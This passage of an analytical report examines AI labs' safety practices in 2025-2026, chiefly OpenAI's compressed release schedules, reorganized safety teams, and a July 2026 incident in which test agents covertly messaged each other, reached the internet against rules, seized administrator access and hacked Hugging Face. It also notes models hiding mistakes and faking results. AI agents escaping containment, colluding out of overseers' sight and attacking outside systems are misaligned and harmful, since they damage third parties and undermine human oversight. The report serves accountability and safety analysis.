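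Simo was surely right that OpenAI didn't build GPT-5.2 in ten days, but a company can spend many months on a model and still cut the last two weeks of testing. Her denial also doesn't rule out an earlier change to the release date. Gemini 3 came out about two weeks before Altman's memo, and OpenAI could have moved the release during that time in response to Google rather than because of the code red, though Simo also said that the model was not a direct response to Gemini 3. An internal launch plan from early November would show whether the date had changed.

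OpenAI gave up at most 20 days, if The Verge was right and the original release date was at the very end of December. If the original date was 15 December, it gave up four. Losing 20 days would have mattered little if the safety tests had already finished, but a great deal if a slow test was still running.

Harvey and Notion, both customers, used their several weeks with the model to find out whether it was useful, so that time doesn't count as safety testing. They praised its coding and its ability to use other software. In Kahn's account, OpenAI's executives didn't say how long the safety testers had. Simo said only that the company releases models when it is confident that staff have followed "the safety protocols".

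OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.2 on the day of its release, as an update to the GPT-5 card. This was much better than with GPT-4o, when users waited 87 days for a card. The GPT-5.2 card covered disallowed content, attempts to bypass safeguards, hallucination, deception and the dangerous capabilities in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI treated the model as "High" in biology and chemistry, as it had GPT-5, and kept largely the same safeguards. Reusing them was reasonable because GPT-5.2 was a small step from a model the company already knew well. OpenAI did not state in the card when the tests began or how long they took, so outsiders cannot compare the testing period with the weeks or months that earlier models had.

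OpenAI probably brought the date forward a little, since The Verge's report fits the pressure that Altman described. But there is no account of a skipped safety test, a reassigned tester or a safety objection that managers overruled. The evidence against OpenAI is weaker here than for GPT-4o, where the testing team's representative admitted that the work had been squeezed.

### A company of newcomers

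According to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to resign in November 2023 unless the board brought back Altman, whom it had just fired. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer, said the company had a little over 1,000 people when he joined in May 2024 and more than 3,000 a year later. Even if nobody had left, only about a quarter of the staff in mid-2025 could have been there when Altman was fired.

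The kind of person OpenAI hired also changed. Fortune (2024) reported that many of the hundreds who joined after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 came from product, sales and marketing, while earlier employees had come from AI research or the safety community. This doesn't prove that the number of safety staff fell, but employees who remembered why the company had adopted a safety rule were increasingly likely to work with people who didn't.

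French-Owen described the effects in *Reflections on OpenAI*, an essay published in July 2025, shortly after he left. He wrote that almost everything breaks when a company grows that fast, including its reporting lines and how it releases products. He saw about half a dozen internal software libraries for the same few jobs. Three or four prototypes of Codex, the coding agent he worked on, existed before the company decided to launch one. Such duplication is a sign of organizational bloat, although rival prototypes can also be a sensible way to find the best design. The team that built Codex launched it in seven weeks.

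He was more positive about safety, and thought outsiders underestimated how much safety work OpenAI did. Many people worked on it, mostly on practical harms such as abuse, self-harm, biological weapons and attacks that hide instructions in a model's input. Fewer worked on theoretical dangers, such as a model that seeks power. He also thought OpenAI should publish more of this work.

French-Owen had left OpenAI on good terms, so he had no grievance against the company and no salary there to protect. His praise is good evidence that OpenAI had a large safety effort in mid-2025. It is weaker evidence about pre-release review, because he built a product and had no obvious reason to know how long testers had to check each model for dangerous capabilities. He also left before the code red and the upheavals of 2026.

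### Where the safety teams went

OpenAI had been breaking up or moving its safety teams since 2024. In May of that year it disbanded its Superalignment team, which had studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people, according to the newsletter Obsolete. In August 2025, four months after the sycophantic GPT-4o update, it moved its Model Behavior team into the larger group that trains models after their first stage, according to a memo seen by TechCrunch. The team's roughly 14 researchers shaped how OpenAI's models interact with people, and they now worked in the same group as the people whose training could harm a model's personality.

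| Date | Change | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI disbands Superalignment | Not clear |
| August 2025 | Model Behavior, about 14 people, loses its separate status | The team that refines models after initial training |
| February 2026 | OpenAI disbands mission alignment, seven people | Various teams |
| July 2026 | Safety systems comes under research | A vice president for research and safety |
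| End of July 2026 | OpenAI divides preparedness work by subject | Specialist leads, who report to the head of safety |

Disbanding the mission alignment team probably did little harm to the testing of models before release. Altman had created the team in September 2024 to promote OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what people can) benefits everyone, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. OpenAI had described the team's concern as keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values" (quoted in Ropek (2026), *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). Neither description mentions testing. The company confirmed that it had reassigned all seven members, and the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". About five months later, he announced that he was leaving after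 nine years of safety research there.

The change in July went much deeper. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, who had defended the shortened tests of o3, told staff he was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, placed the safety teams under Mia Glaese, already a vice president of research and head of alignment. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader.

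Chen explained the reasons in a memo to staff that Zeff reported for Wired. He wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster, that "release cycles have come down greatly in turn", and that as a result "we have bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". The memo is the best evidence in the episode that speed was straining safety work, because Chen was one of the executives responsible for the speed and was writing to colleagues who could tell whether he was right.

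Frequent releases can quickly strain safety reviewers. Suppose a proper review takes six weeks. If OpenAI releases a model every twelve weeks, reviewers are busy with releases half the time and can use the other half to design better tests. If it releases one every four weeks, roughly the gap between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, they have an average of one and a half models under review at once. They then have three times as much release work and no time for new tests. The number of days given to any single model doesn't show how tired the reviewers are. OpenAI can respond by hiring reviewers, automating tests or shortening each review.

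Chen also argued that safety staff would now have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. In the same week, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, its best model yet for long coding tasks, and said it had shown concerning misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing an unflattering result, but Chen's statements don't make clear whether safety staff had recommended the release, which is more important.

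OpenAI had a strong financial reason to release GPT-5.6 quickly. The company's annualized revenue rose from $24 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion in August 2026, and most of the increase came from GPT-5.6, which had been on sale for five weeks. Even just over half of the increase would be about $8 billion a year, or roughly $670 million a month. Some of those customers would have come anyway after a delay, but a tester who asked for another month would still have been asking OpenAI to give up a lot of revenue.

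### Five reorganizations and the fight for attention

By mid-August, OpenAI had been through nearly five reorganizations that year, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Chinese in 龙's *OpenAI内部动荡加剧*. That is about one every six or seven weeks. If a tester needs three weeks after each change to learn who now handles a problem, they would spend almost half their time without settled contacts. The actual disruption was probably smaller, because some of the changes mainly affected sales and management. In April, for example, executives had to divide up Simo's duties when she went on medical leave (Axios, *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons*, 2026).

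The Financial Times also cited a person familiar with the company who said that executives were competing for Altman's attention and that Simo, who had become a part-time adviser in July, was still running things from behind the scenes. OpenAI responded that she was doing an adviser's job. Several executives, including Lightcap and Achiam, had moved into new or vaguely defined roles months before they left.

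Internal politics can weaken a safety review even if nobody intends it to. A tester with a worrying result has to take it to someone with influence, who is hard to identify when senior people's titles no longer show how much power they have. Joshua Saxe described something similar at Meta, where people competed for the most prominent responsibilities. But the claim about OpenAI comes from very few anonymous sources, and none of the reported examples involves a safety decision.

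Two people said that staff felt exhausted and frustrated, and that some saw the company's recent buyback of employees' shares as a chance to leave. OpenAI had bought back almost $7 billion of shares, and some employees received more than $10 million each. A tester who has just become rich can afford to resign over a principle or because of tiredness, so the buyback makes it harder to tell whether a departure reflects a judgment about safety.

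Four leaders concerned with safety or ethics left or announced their departure in about six weeks. They were Heidecke, Achiam, the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists them alongside commercial executives who left at about the same time. One Axios source called the wider departures a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders. An investor told the Financial Times that companies often put their organization in order before going public, and that some people had left for health reasons.

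These explanations fit the commercial executives better than the safety leaders. OpenAI publicly thanked Heidecke, and nobody in these reports accused him or the other three of poor work. They may still have left for ordinary reasons, such as a better offer after several years in a tiring job. Whatever the reason, their successors had to learn the work during a reorganization, which Wired described as messy for the teams working on the alignment of OpenAI's most powerful models.

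### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

The preparedness team assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophes and worked on ways to prevent them. In mid-August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. The disbanding came soon after the company disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Senior people in existing teams took over its work on biological risk, cyber risk and other subjects. The team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, moved to studying the safety of AI that improves itself.

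OpenAI denied the Financial Times report on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said in a statement (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). The spokesperson said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain, "our head of safety". The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin admitted that repeating the newspaper's account before asking OpenAI for comment was a mistake.

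The two accounts agree on more than the word "disbanded" suggests. In both, the work continues, and senior specialists divide responsibility for it by subject. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and Scandinaro's new subject matches one of the three areas in OpenAI's statement. The accounts differ on whether these specialists are still one team. OpenAI can truthfully say they are if sharing a boss is enough to make them a team. But if a team needs its own manager whose whole job is catastrophic risk, the Financial Times seems to be right, unless someone has replaced Scandinaro in that job.

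Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the new arrangement as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", as quoted in CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. There is a good case for this, because a biologist who works with the people choosing the training data can ask them to leave out dangerous material. If the biologist is on a separate team, they may see the model only when it is nearly finished, and can then ask only for a filter or a delay, both of which cost the company more. The red teamers whom Ren and colleagues interviewed in China complained about this kind of late start.

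But abilities can also be dangerous in combination. Suppose one specialist finds that a model is fairly good at hacking, another finds that it can work for days without help, and a third finds that it sometimes hides mistakes. Each result may fall just below the level that requires action. Someone who sees all three might conclude that the model could break into a computer, stay there and conceal what it had done. Constantin makes a similar objection, arguing that no single team now has a complete view.

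OpenAI's three subjects follow the main categories of its Preparedness Framework, so the division makes some sense. The April 2025 version of the framework also listed dangers that OpenAI was still learning to measure, including long-range autonomy and deliberate underperformance in tests. These dangers span all three subjects, and the spokesperson named no leader for them. Jain may have assigned them to someone, but if not, they are the most likely to be neglected in a busy month.

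Jain can see all the subjects, and so can the Safety Advisory Group if it still reviews the evidence on each model, but neither fully replaces a team. When Heidecke held Jain's job, it covered model alignment and the design of training rewards as well as preparedness, so whoever holds it has to divide their attention between catastrophic risk and other work. A committee like the Safety Advisory Group can combine only the results included in the file it reviews.

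Jain's position gives the specialists some independence, because their boss works on safety and not on a product. But in July, Jain reported to Glaese, who was in charge of both research and safety. An executive with both responsibilities can delay a training run without having to persuade another department, but may be reluctant to do so if they have promised the model by a certain date.

### Telling integration from loss

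The two accounts should differ in what the specialists do when a model is being built and when they object to something. The same organization chart would fit both accounts, so it can't show which is closer to the truth.

| What to look at | If integration is working | If OpenAI has lost the whole picture |
|---|---|---|
| When specialists first test a model | During training, early enough to change it | Close to release |
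| Risks that combine several subjects | A named person assesses them together before sign-off | Each leader approves one subject |
| Objections | Some delay a launch before anything has gone wrong | Delays follow accidents |
| Staff time | The hours spent on catastrophic risk hold steady or rise | Specialists drift into product work before launches |

Much of this evidence exists in calendars, meeting notes and records of computing use, and an outside auditor could examine it without publishing dangerous details. A few dated cases would be more persuasive than a general assurance that safety is integrated. The most persuasive would be a launch that OpenAI postponed because two specialists compared results that had each seemed acceptable and saw a danger.

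The public evidence from the following months is mixed. In August, OpenAI quickly warned about Astra's hacking ability and decided to slow work on the model, which suggests that its cyber specialists could still do their job and that managers listened to them. The episode doesn't test the objection about the whole picture, because the danger was confined to cybersecurity. OpenAI's two-week training pause was a larger sacrifice, but it came only after an intrusion.

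By early October, OpenAI had also delayed a model release over safety concerns, according to 720 The Voice's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). The delay suggests that OpenAI had not given up on safety review, regardless of what it called its teams.

### The resignation of the man who wrote the safety reports

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI moved from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarizes his complaint as one about culture rather than a missing rule. He wanted the leading labs to work as rigorously as nuclear power plants.

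Robinson objected in particular to the company's habit of releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment. This approach "guarantees periodic failures", he wrote, and the failures grow as the models become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). The approach has advantages, since the sycophantic update to GPT-4o showed that a fault can pass every planned test and become obvious within days of release. It works best when engineers can reverse the damage, as they could with a flattering chatbot but not with a stolen database.

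Robinson's account deserves more weight than those of most former employees. Assembling a system card requires asking every testing team for its results, so he would have noticed when they arrived late or incomplete. After three and a half years, he was also one of the longest-serving people at OpenAI and could compare 2026 with the time before the company's fastest growth. *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026) reports that he repeated on NPR, under his own name, that the "culture is broken". That is a judgment, however, and a list of the 12 launches with the days allowed for each set of tests would be much stronger evidence.

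The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also recently parted ways with three safety researchers over an alleged leak. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch, which covered Robinson's resignation, reported no connection between the two events. The company had a legitimate reason to protect sensitive information, though colleagues who saw the three leave may have become more careful about putting criticism in writing. OpenAI responded to Robinson that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Even so, the people who carry out those practices could still have too little time between launches.

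## Missed warnings before the Hugging Face incident, 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal test left their test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two employees had told executives months earlier that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its tests closely enough, and staff saw signs of trouble three more times between late May and early July. The only direct link between a missed warning and the release schedule is the executives' reported answer to those two employees. The later warnings probably failed because different teams each saw part of the problem and took it for something familiar.

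Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and a shorter companion, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, both published on 26 August 2026.

| Date | Signal | Who saw it | Response | Days before the intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months earlier | Emails about weak monitoring | Two employees, then executives | No extra security measures, according to the employees | Unknown |
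| Late May | Agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet against the rules | An internal team | Leaders handling the July outage did not know | About 46 |
| 27 June | Alert about agents probing the internal network | On-call staff | The test continued | 14 |
| 5 July | Outage, with signs of a takeover | Incident responders and their leaders | Repairs, then tests resumed on 7 July | 6 |
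| 11 July | Intrusion into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI | None until an alert on 19 July | 0 |

### The emails about monitoring

Two OpenAI employees wrote that the company was not properly monitoring the capabilities or security of its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, according to a New York Times report carried in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

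The newspaper's reporters saw the emails, so the warning is well documented. The claim that no new security measures followed comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously. It is also unclear exactly when they wrote, which models they meant and which executives replied. OpenAI staff said that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a fuller Chinese summary of the same report, but that doesn't show that either of them answered the emails.

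The executives could have slowed the tests or paid for more monitoring. But they could weigh the employees' prediction of a problem against earlier tests that had apparently gone well, which is how normalization of deviance usually works. Haste is still the best explanation for the executives' response, because it is the reason they reportedly gave.

The employees' complaint was specific and turned out to be correct. OpenAI has software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags bad behaviour. By July it was using this software on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on the tests that led to the intrusion. Acting on the emails might have led OpenAI to monitor those tests too, although the employees may have had other tests in mind.

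Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company takes every security concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged that OpenAI needs to move faster. He did not deny the exchange in his quoted remarks.

Outsiders who reported security flaws described similar trouble getting through. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI they had found a way into its systems. Stuckey at first scolded them for going so far to demonstrate it, but later apologized, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that could expose a user's private chats. He said his report sat in the official queue until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. Both cases happened too late to have caused the missed warnings, but Wardle's experience suggests that OpenAI acted on a warning faster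 if the sender knew the right person.

### What a team saw in late May

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents that were supposed to work alone left notes for each other. The team also saw agents reach the internet against the rules of their task.

The team's most obvious comparison was with ordinary cheating. Models often find unintended ways to score well on a task, and OpenAI describes preventing this as a constant effort. It had fixed the vast majority of the tricks it had found. A researcher could easily have seen agents swapping notes as one more trick to fix before the next training run, while a security engineer might have seen it as a sign that the isolation between the agents had failed.

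OpenAI hasn't said which team this was or whether its members could stop the run themselves. It has said that the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board. The best explanation for this missed warning is therefore divided ownership and, to a lesser extent, a false sense of familiarity. There is no evidence that anyone kept quiet to protect a release date.

A fair number of researchers may have known about the message boards before the incident. Several told outside investigators that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorized message boards since at least May (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). But they were interviewed after the incident, and some may have learned about the earlier boards only then.

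### The decision to let the test continue

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning OpenAI's internal research network. The responders traced the scanning to a hacking test called ExploitGym. They also found that the agents were using a message board and moving through the network via a shared service. On-call staff then advised that stopping the test was unnecessary.

This is the hardest decision in the timeline to defend because the responders already knew so much, but the context helps explain it. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, so an alert about hacking may have looked like a sign that the test was working. OpenAI had also turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The staff had no earlier disaster to compare the incident with, and OpenAI later called it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization.

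Unfamiliarity is therefore probably the main explanation, though weak monitoring also contributed. Agents had gained administrator access to the shared service on 26 June, the day before the alert, but responders did not find evidence of this until 5 July. When the on-call staff assessed the alert, the situation was already worse than it looked to them.

The technical report doesn't make clear who had the authority to order a stop. On-call staff "advised" that stopping was "not required", which suggests that someone else could have decided differently, but OpenAI doesn't name that person. The advice also put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to stop, as at NASA before the *Challenger* launch.

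Stopping the test would probably have caused only a short delay. Suppose a proper investigation would have halted it for one day. OpenAI later paused training for 14 days, so counting only lost time, a one-day halt was worth it if it had more than a 1-in-14 chance, about 7%, of preventing an incident that led to such a pause. The on-call staff couldn't have known how long the later pause would be, and they may have thought the chance was far below 7%. But counting the harm to Hugging Face as well would lower that threshold.

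### Two days from outage to restart

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy activity knocked out the shared service. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert the next day, and this time the responders found that someone or something had taken over the service with administrator powers. They took it offline, kept a copy of its storage and cancelled the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt version running about five and a half hours after opening the security incident. OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker on 6 July, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

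The responders quickly closed the hole and warned the software's maker, which would be a competent response to an ordinary software flaw. But the models that had found the hole were still being tested and could look for another. On 8 July, agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board.

According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response on 5 July did not know that the message board existed or grasp what communication between agents could mean. Responders had identified the board only eight days earlier. Their finding may never have reached the leaders, or may have reached them in a form that made it sound unimportant. The storage that responders had just preserved probably also contained evidence of the board.

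Divided ownership again seems the best explanation for the missed warnings. The team in May knew about the message board and the internet access, the on-call staff in June knew about the board and the movement through the network, and the leaders in July knew about the takeover. Someone who knew all of this would have had good reason to ask why the agents were doing these things before restarting the tests.

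The people at OpenAI who handled the outage clearly had the power to stop the tests, since the tests did not resume until 7 July. It is less clear who approved the restart and what evidence that person needed. Haste may have contributed, because two days is very little time to investigate a takeover, but OpenAI has not published any message or instruction that shows it did.

### The week before OpenAI understood

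The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also noted. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

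OpenAI found the source of the intrusion partly by luck. On 19 July, its security tool flagged unusual activity in its network that at first seemed unrelated. While investigating, staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and on 20 July the two companies realized that they were probably investigating the same attack. That was nine days after the intrusion began and seven days after it ended. Hugging Face had also found one of OpenAI's server addresses in its own investigation, so it might have identified the source anyway.

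Weak monitoring explains this delay better than haste or divided ownership, because for most of the week nobody at OpenAI had a signal to pass on. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, since the company improved the software's ability to spot such behaviour after learning what to look for. An extra day of warning is also much less than the six weeks that had passed since the team's observation in May.

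OpenAI took several days to stop the models even after it knew what had happened. It began stopping the hacking tests shortly after it investigated the alert of 19 July, and blocked them from running on 20 July. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible, but they found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI is now building tools that can find and halt tests across the company. Anyone with authority to order a stop in June would not have had these tools, although halting one test is much easier than halting every use of a model.

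### How much of this was schedule pressure

Schedule pressure might have affected every link in this chain, but the evidence is very uneven.

| Event | Evidence of schedule pressure | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to the emails | Documented: executives reportedly cited release dates | Haste |
| Observation in late May | None | Divided ownership |
| Decision of 27 June | Inferred from the earlier answer | Unfamiliarity |
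| Restart on 7 July | Inferred from the speed of the restart | Divided ownership, perhaps with haste |
| Delay until 20 July | Inferred from the earlier lack of investment in monitoring | Weak monitoring |

OpenAI never intended to release the model that drove most of the attack, so that model had no launch date to meet. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents involved ran on it. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did sell to customers. A rushed launch is therefore a less direct explanation for the incident, although research can have deadlines too, and the internal model may have been useful for developing later products.

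Other people have filled the gaps with inferences. Obsolete's *The AI race was already out of control* links OpenAI's decisions to its having fallen behind Anthropic, and points to constant turnover among OpenAI's safety leaders. Joshua Saxe, a security company's chief technology officer who previously worked on AI security at Meta, told the New York Times that OpenAI's security was what one would expect from a research lab that had grown extremely fast and cared more about beating competitors than protecting its infrastructure. Both explanations fit the timeline, but neither Obsolete nor Saxe identifies anyone who ignored an alert because a launch was close.

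The reorganizations are another possible cause. This timeline shows the kind of coordination trouble Mark Chen described in his July memo to staff. But OpenAI didn't divide up the preparedness team's work until the end of July, so that change can't have caused the missed warnings.

In September, OpenAI came close to accepting that its pace was a problem. It disclosed more cases of worrying behaviour in tests, including models that made up information, and said the industry had not solved these problems well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*). The statement was about the whole industry's future, so it doesn't establish why OpenAI's staff let a test continue in June.

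### OpenAI's explanation and its remark about hindsight

OpenAI mainly blamed how its models had learned to behave, the lack of safeguards on internal tests, and previously unknown software flaws. It said weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warnings also contributed. OpenAI did not cite pressure to release models as a cause in either of its August documents.

In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but in the summary published the same day, it wrote "should have". With the second wording, OpenAI admitted that it fell short, not just that a better response was possible. The company had legal reasons to choose its words carefully, since Alabama's attorney general had sent it a subpoena that week, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026).

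OpenAI did not claim that an earlier response would certainly have prevented the breach. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes a little further than the company did. If staff had stopped the June test but left the models and the shared service unchanged, the same thing might have happened in the next test.

The argument that the warnings are clear only in hindsight is strongest for late May, because a few odd notes between agents look much more ominous to someone who knows what happened in July. It is weaker for 27 June, when staff had already worked out what the agents were doing, and weaker still for the emails, which described the lack of monitoring in advance.

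OpenAI now plans to centralize its response to such incidents. It is defining which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who can stop a test or approve its restart. The plan also includes the 30-minute rule for the most serious alerts.

This plan fits the failures in May, June and July well. Its triggers include unauthorized coordination between agents and attempts to get past security boundaries, so events like the May observation and the June alert should lead to escalation in future. Central control could also make one person responsible for connecting separate warnings. But that person could receive far more alerts than they can read, and would still miss any warning that nobody sends.

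The plan covers staff who notice a model misbehaving, so it is less help to the two employees who wrote the emails. They were complaining that OpenAI was not watching closely enough to notice misbehavior. The obvious remedy was to spend money or delay a test, and better rules for emergencies don't require an executive to do either.

Early results were mixed. In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had got past new safeguards and reached the internet. Staff who reviewed older records found earlier cases of unauthorized access that nobody had noticed. But this time managers acted on researchers' safety concerns and cancelled the model's release, at considerable cost.

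Any such system also relies on employees being willing to speak up. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, wrote to the company's oversight bodies that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to do so. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny being the source of a leak to the press. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and they recall that OpenAI was writing its policies for it "in real time". They were defending themselves, but they also praised the company, writing that staff used to be able to raise concerns and disagree openly. If so, the problem before July was what happened after employees raised concerns, not a failure to raise them.

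### What three people could check in six days

OpenAI invited outsiders to study the incident, though it was not obliged to. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at its offices over three visits. Only the first visit was originally planned, but OpenAI invited them back and gave them much more data. Greenblatt said their understanding changed greatly during the last visit.

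OpenAI limited the inquiry to events from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the observation in late May and the alert of 19 July. The three investigators concentrated on the last week of that period and on what the agents did. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were outside their remit, and that they were not asked to confirm the claims in the company's report. The inquiry therefore provides good independent evidence about the models, but very little about how people at OpenAI handled the warnings. For that, outsiders still depend on the company's own account and on what employees told reporters.

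Even within the scope, the work was far too much for three people. They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and only 18 person-days on site, or about 72 records per person per day. Many records ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and a person reading at normal speed would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens.

They therefore relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two AI models involved in the attack, to do the reading. They found several errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they wrote that they had disclosed any removals important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted computing credits worth about $400,000.

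Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that the company whose models escaped chose the investigators and decided what they could see. The investigators partly agree. They wrote that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and editing choices, though they stand by their conclusions. METR has since called for independent experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. To investigate the missed warnings, they would also need the on-call notes from 27 June and the record of who approved the restart on 7 July.

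### Similar incidents at other labs

Within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests, Sabin reported. 凤凰网 also names Google and notes that the companies had not known about the attacks while they were happening. METR had documented 44 cases across the major developers in which agents escaped tests, faked results or acted against their users' intentions.

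OpenAI's culture can't fully explain why its models escaped. Saxe told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI had become powerful enough within the previous six months to automate hacking. If so, several labs were running tests designed for weaker models at about the same time. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and researchers don't expect better security alone to solve this.

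Competition could still have contributed to these incidents, because all four companies were competing with each other. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, argues in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong* that a company in a race has little reason to add safety controls unless its rivals do too. His argument rests on incentives, and he offers no evidence about particular decisions, but it would explain why companies with different cultures had similar failures.

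OpenAI had the most known cases, with about a dozen in which its systems broke into other organizations or tried to. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee and longstanding critic, blamed the company's poor security and careless training, though he added that other AI companies were not much better. A higher count can also come from a more thorough search. OpenAI reviewed millions of records of its models' behaviour after July, and a lab that checks ten times as many records as a rival will find about ten times as many problems even if its models behave equally well.

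The other labs' incidents also show little about how their staff handled warnings, because a model can escape from a well-run lab before anyone has a chance to stop it. At OpenAI, nearly eight weeks passed between the team's observation in late May and the first steps to stop the tests in July. If employees at Anthropic, Meta and Google also saw early signs and took weeks to act, the cause is probably something the labs share, such as inexperience with agents this capable or the pace of competition. If those labs instead stopped their tests within a day or two of the first sign, OpenAI's divided teams and its hurry to release models probably contributed much more to the delay.

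## xAI and Anthropic: a small safety staff and a fast-growing lab

OpenAI and Meta were both large, hurried and often reorganized, so it is hard to tell how much each condition affected their safety reviews. xAI and Anthropic competed with the same rivals but differed more sharply from each other. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 and which makes the chatbot Grok, had two or three people on its AI safety team for most of 2025. Anthropic had at least four teams assessing a single model in early 2026.

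xAI's worst failure came mainly from its leaders' priorities, because staff had already warned them of the danger. Anthropic tested far more but still ran short of time, and in February 2026 it withdrew a promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind.

### How many people worked on safety at xAI

Two people gave the figure of two or three to the Washington Post for *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, an investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons with Grok. OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people on similar teams.

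The count leaves out xAI's senior staff in charge of product safety and model behaviour, as well as the safety teams at X, the social network Musk also owns. But three of the senior employees responsible for these areas announced in early December 2025 that they were leaving. That month, xAI built its image-editing tools into X.

The number of safety staff at xAI in 2026 is unknown. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI that February, and the lab is now called SpaceXAI. In *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026), a former employee said that the safety team had been let go and that "Safety is a dead org at xAI". Another said there was "zero safety whatsoever". Musk's new organization chart showed four product areas and no safety team. "Zero" is an exaggeration, since the first former employee mentioned basic filters for images of child abuse, and xAI was advertising safety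 jobs around the same time. But both had worked there recently, and the chart supports their view that safety had low standing at the lab.

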